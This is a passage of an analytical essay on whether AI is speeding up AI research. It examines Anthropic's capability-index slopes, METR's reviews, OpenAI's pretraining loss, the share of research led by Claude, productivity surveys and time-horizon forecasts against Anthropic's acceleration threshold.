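| The same index, all developers' models | It uses the same kind of scores but includes other companies' models. | Rising 1.4 times as fast |
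| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It shows how badly a model predicts unseen code before any later training. | Falling 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 |
| METR's time horizon | It gives the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. | Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7 |
| Leading AI companies' revenue | It counts what customers pay. | Growing 8-fold a year in 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025 |
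| Code per Anthropic engineer | It counts the code that each engineer adds per day, including code that Claude wrote. | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 |
| Research work led by Claude | It is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led, as rated by Anthropic's own models. | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |

If Anthropic's threshold depended only on these numbers, OpenAI's losses would put the industry far past it, the index for Anthropic's models would put Anthropic just short of it, and the index for all developers would put the industry well short of it.

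However, the threshold counts only acceleration that AI causes, and hiring more people or buying more chips can also speed up progress. Anthropic therefore uses the overall pace mainly to rule the danger out, reasoning that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. But if research without AI would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, AI could double that slower pace and the overall pace would stay the same. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that using AI internally has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

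### The slope of a capability index

Anthropic measures how fast its models improve with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the index drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic took the best setting of each of its models and dropped any model that had not set a new record. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

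The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on which of three dates Anthropic used, each matching one of the three models before Mythos Preview. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model's score precisely, so the score had a large margin of error. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

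The two-line method resembles the one in the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, which detected a doubling of speed within two to three months in simulations. But a bend in the line may not reflect a lasting change of speed. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year. In one case, a new model adds a single jump of 6 points, and progress then continues at the old rate. In the other, the rate doubles permanently. The table gives the total rise since the break and, in brackets, how the average speed compares with the old one.

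| Time since the break | One jump | Lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 points (3 times) | 6 points (2 times) |
| 6 months | 12 points (2 times) | 12 points (2 times) |
| 1 year | 18 points (1.5 times) | 24 points (2 times) |
| 2 years | 30 points (1.25 times) | 48 points (2 times) |

After three months the jump looks like the bigger acceleration, and after six months comparing the two end points can't separate the cases. Scores from several models released after the break would help, but only if they were precise.

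Anthropic's later system cards describe the bend as a one-time jump. In June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5's research abilities "on the expected trendline". By September, it had three recent models with AECI scores between 159 and 162, and concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the whole line without changing its slope. The evidence was weak. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169, so the score could be off by several months of progress. Despite its higher AECI, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, a test in which models diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved.

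METR reached a different conclusion two months later, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the company. It estimated that since October 2025 the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

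METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

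### Who or what caused the acceleration

In April Anthropic gave several reasons why the bend did not show that AI had doubled the pace. The people behind the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Any help would have come from earlier models, so the bend could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute. When Anthropic looked into early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported.

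Fourth, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

METR later attributed more of the acceleration to AI, guessing that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But the 80% figure is a judgment by people who had seen the evidence, and readers who haven't seen that evidence can't check the figure.

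A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the best estimate is also about 2. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a higher factor plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

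Anthropic nevertheless judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR (2026) tested the model before release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Neither finding settles the dispute, because a model could double the pace of research without being able to do all of it.

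### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published a very different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in nine months as it would have in five years at the old rate.

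The early slope is so small that a slight error in it would change the factor of seven a lot. If the loss had really fallen by 0.044 a year before the break, the factor would be 3.5. An error of that size is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the set of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement.

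The acceleration would be larger if progress were measured in doublings of training computation instead of loss. Part of the loss is irreducible, and in the usual scaling formulas the rest, the avoidable loss, shrinks as a power of training computation. Cutting the avoidable loss from 0.10 to 0.05 takes 2.4 times as many doublings as cutting it from 0.20 to 0.15, though the loss falls by the same amount. If OpenAI's models are getting close to the irreducible loss, progress in the methods and computing power behind them has sped up by more than a factor of seven. Nobody knows how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible, so nobody can calculate the true figure.

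The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An analyst who watched only the loss would have concluded that little happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, when reasoning models appeared.

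The two kinds of measure therefore disagree about when progress sped up as well as by how much. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when the loss was almost flat, but shows no comparable change in 2026, when the loss was falling fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized in December that differences in how well models use additional output tokens might explain why the loss breaks from its trend while the ECI doesn't.

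The sudden fall in the loss could also have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that when OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power in a few months. If this is right, the loss will return to a slower decline once OpenAI has caught up, and a forecast that extends the 2026 trend would show the loss falling much too fast.

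### Shares of work and gains in productivity

A more direct measure is the share of research that AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The share would reach 90% in about 15 months if it kept rising by 25 points every half year, or in less than six months if the ratio of Claude-led work to other work kept growing by the same factor. The remaining work is probably harder to hand over, so the share may rise more slowly than either forecast.

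The share of work that AI leads does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. In practice, AI also helps with work that people lead, so the share could understate its effect. The share could overstate the effect if Claude leads mainly projects that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's own models rated who led the work, which is another source of error.

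Code output per engineer is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A securities filing in October gave a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and no other measure of the company's progress shows a similar increase.

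Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that people can misjudge how AI affects their own speed. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

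Partly because of this result, METR suspects that the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview is an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

The programmers' results have since improved. In data that METR (2026) published in February, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes this kind of trial less reliable.

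### How the time allowed changed the leader

An alternative is to give people and AI systems the same research problems. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, which contains seven machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. More than 60 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

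With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. The agents worked quickly but gained less from extra time. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. From the two-hour results alone, a forecaster would have thought that AI had overtaken researchers in 2024, but the 32-hour results suggested that it had a long way to go.

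RE-Bench describes the AI of 2024. By April 2026, Mythos Preview exceeded the top human scores on Anthropic's own set of short research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that a model lacked research skills. One task is to speed up a program for specialised chips. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Going from one hour of work to eight therefore multiplies the program's speed by 50, but going from eight to 40 multiplies it by only 1.5.

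| Model | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with experimental software around it | 427 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times |

By this measure, the software around Opus 4.6 made more difference than the step to Mythos Preview. Anthropic converts results into hours of human work only up to 300 times, so it doesn't state how much expert work 399 or 427 times would represent.

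### From time horizons to dates

Some forecasters use time horizons to predict when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Project published one such model in 2025 as part of the research for its scenario *AI 2027*. One of the model's methods extends METR's trend in the 80%-reliability time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The forecasters had to guess how long that horizon must be, because nobody knows.

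Current figures illustrate the effect of the guess. Suppose the 50% horizon was one working week in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. With the average slope in METR's early data, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The table shows when each horizon would reach various lengths.

| Reliability | One working month | One working year | Ten working years |
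|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 80% | End of 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 99% | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2031 |

These dates span more than four years, even though they all come from one trend and one starting point. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% makes the forecast date 28 months later, a slightly larger delay than lengthening the required horizon from a month to ten years. If the doubling time went back to 7 months, the date for ten years of work at 80% reliability would move from early 2030 to 2033.

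The shape of the trend matters as much. The AI Futures Project also considered a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.6 months, any number of doublings would then take less than 36 months in total. AI would reach every horizon, however long, before September 2029, and all nine dates in the table would fall between spring 2027 and spring 2029. The required horizon therefore matters far less in this version than it would if growth stayed exponential. Few of METR's tasks take people longer than a week or two, so they can't show which version is right.

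Past forecasts give a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people who have done very well in forecasting contests) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

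The size of the forecasts' errors also depends on the unit. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast was about 10% too low, or at least five months too late. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September, an error of 62 percentage points, or a factor of 33 in the odds of a correct answer.

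Todd's check is good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks and revenue in this period, but weaker evidence that they are too cautious now, since one unexpected burst of progress could have produced most of the errors at once. It also provides little evidence about research that needs judgment, where METR still found models below expert level in September.

### When several measures agree

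People who believe that AI research is speeding up can point out that the AECI, time horizons, pretraining loss and revenue have all accelerated. Any one of these measures could be misleading, but it would be a strange coincidence if they were all misleading in the same direction.

This argument is stronger the more independent the measures are. Suppose that acceleration is as likely as not, and that each measure is three times as likely to bend upwards if the acceleration is real. One measure bending upwards raises the probability of acceleration to 75%, two independent ones raise it to 90%, and three raise it to 96%. If all three share the same flaw, they count as one, and the probability stays at 75%.

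Several of these measures share flaws. The AECI and the time horizon both rely largely on checkable tasks and cover many of the same models. Anthropic's estimate of the work that Claude leads relies on ratings by Claude models, so a tendency to overrate their own contribution could grow from one model to the next.

Revenue has neither problem, but the companies' combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold in 2026, even with each company growing at a steady rate.

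A similar argument applies to the capability indices. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and then stayed constant. Training models to reason could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI did. On this view, the speedup that METR measured in 2026 had the same cause as an earlier one, which happened before AI agents could help much with research.

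Pretraining loss is the most independent of the measures because it involves no tasks or judges. It supports the claim that something sped up in 2026, but the speedup it shows differs in size and timing from those in the other measures and has a plausible separate explanation. There is good evidence that models have recently improved faster on checkable tasks, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is much weaker, and most of it is secret.

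If each company got a single speedup from a new training method, its index scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new pace, and OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. If AI is instead driving a feedback loop, the lines should bend upwards again in 2027 without a matching increase in staff or computing power. A second bend would be stronger evidence of a feedback loop if it appeared in the losses of several companies, each measured on the same text throughout, as well as in their benchmark scores.
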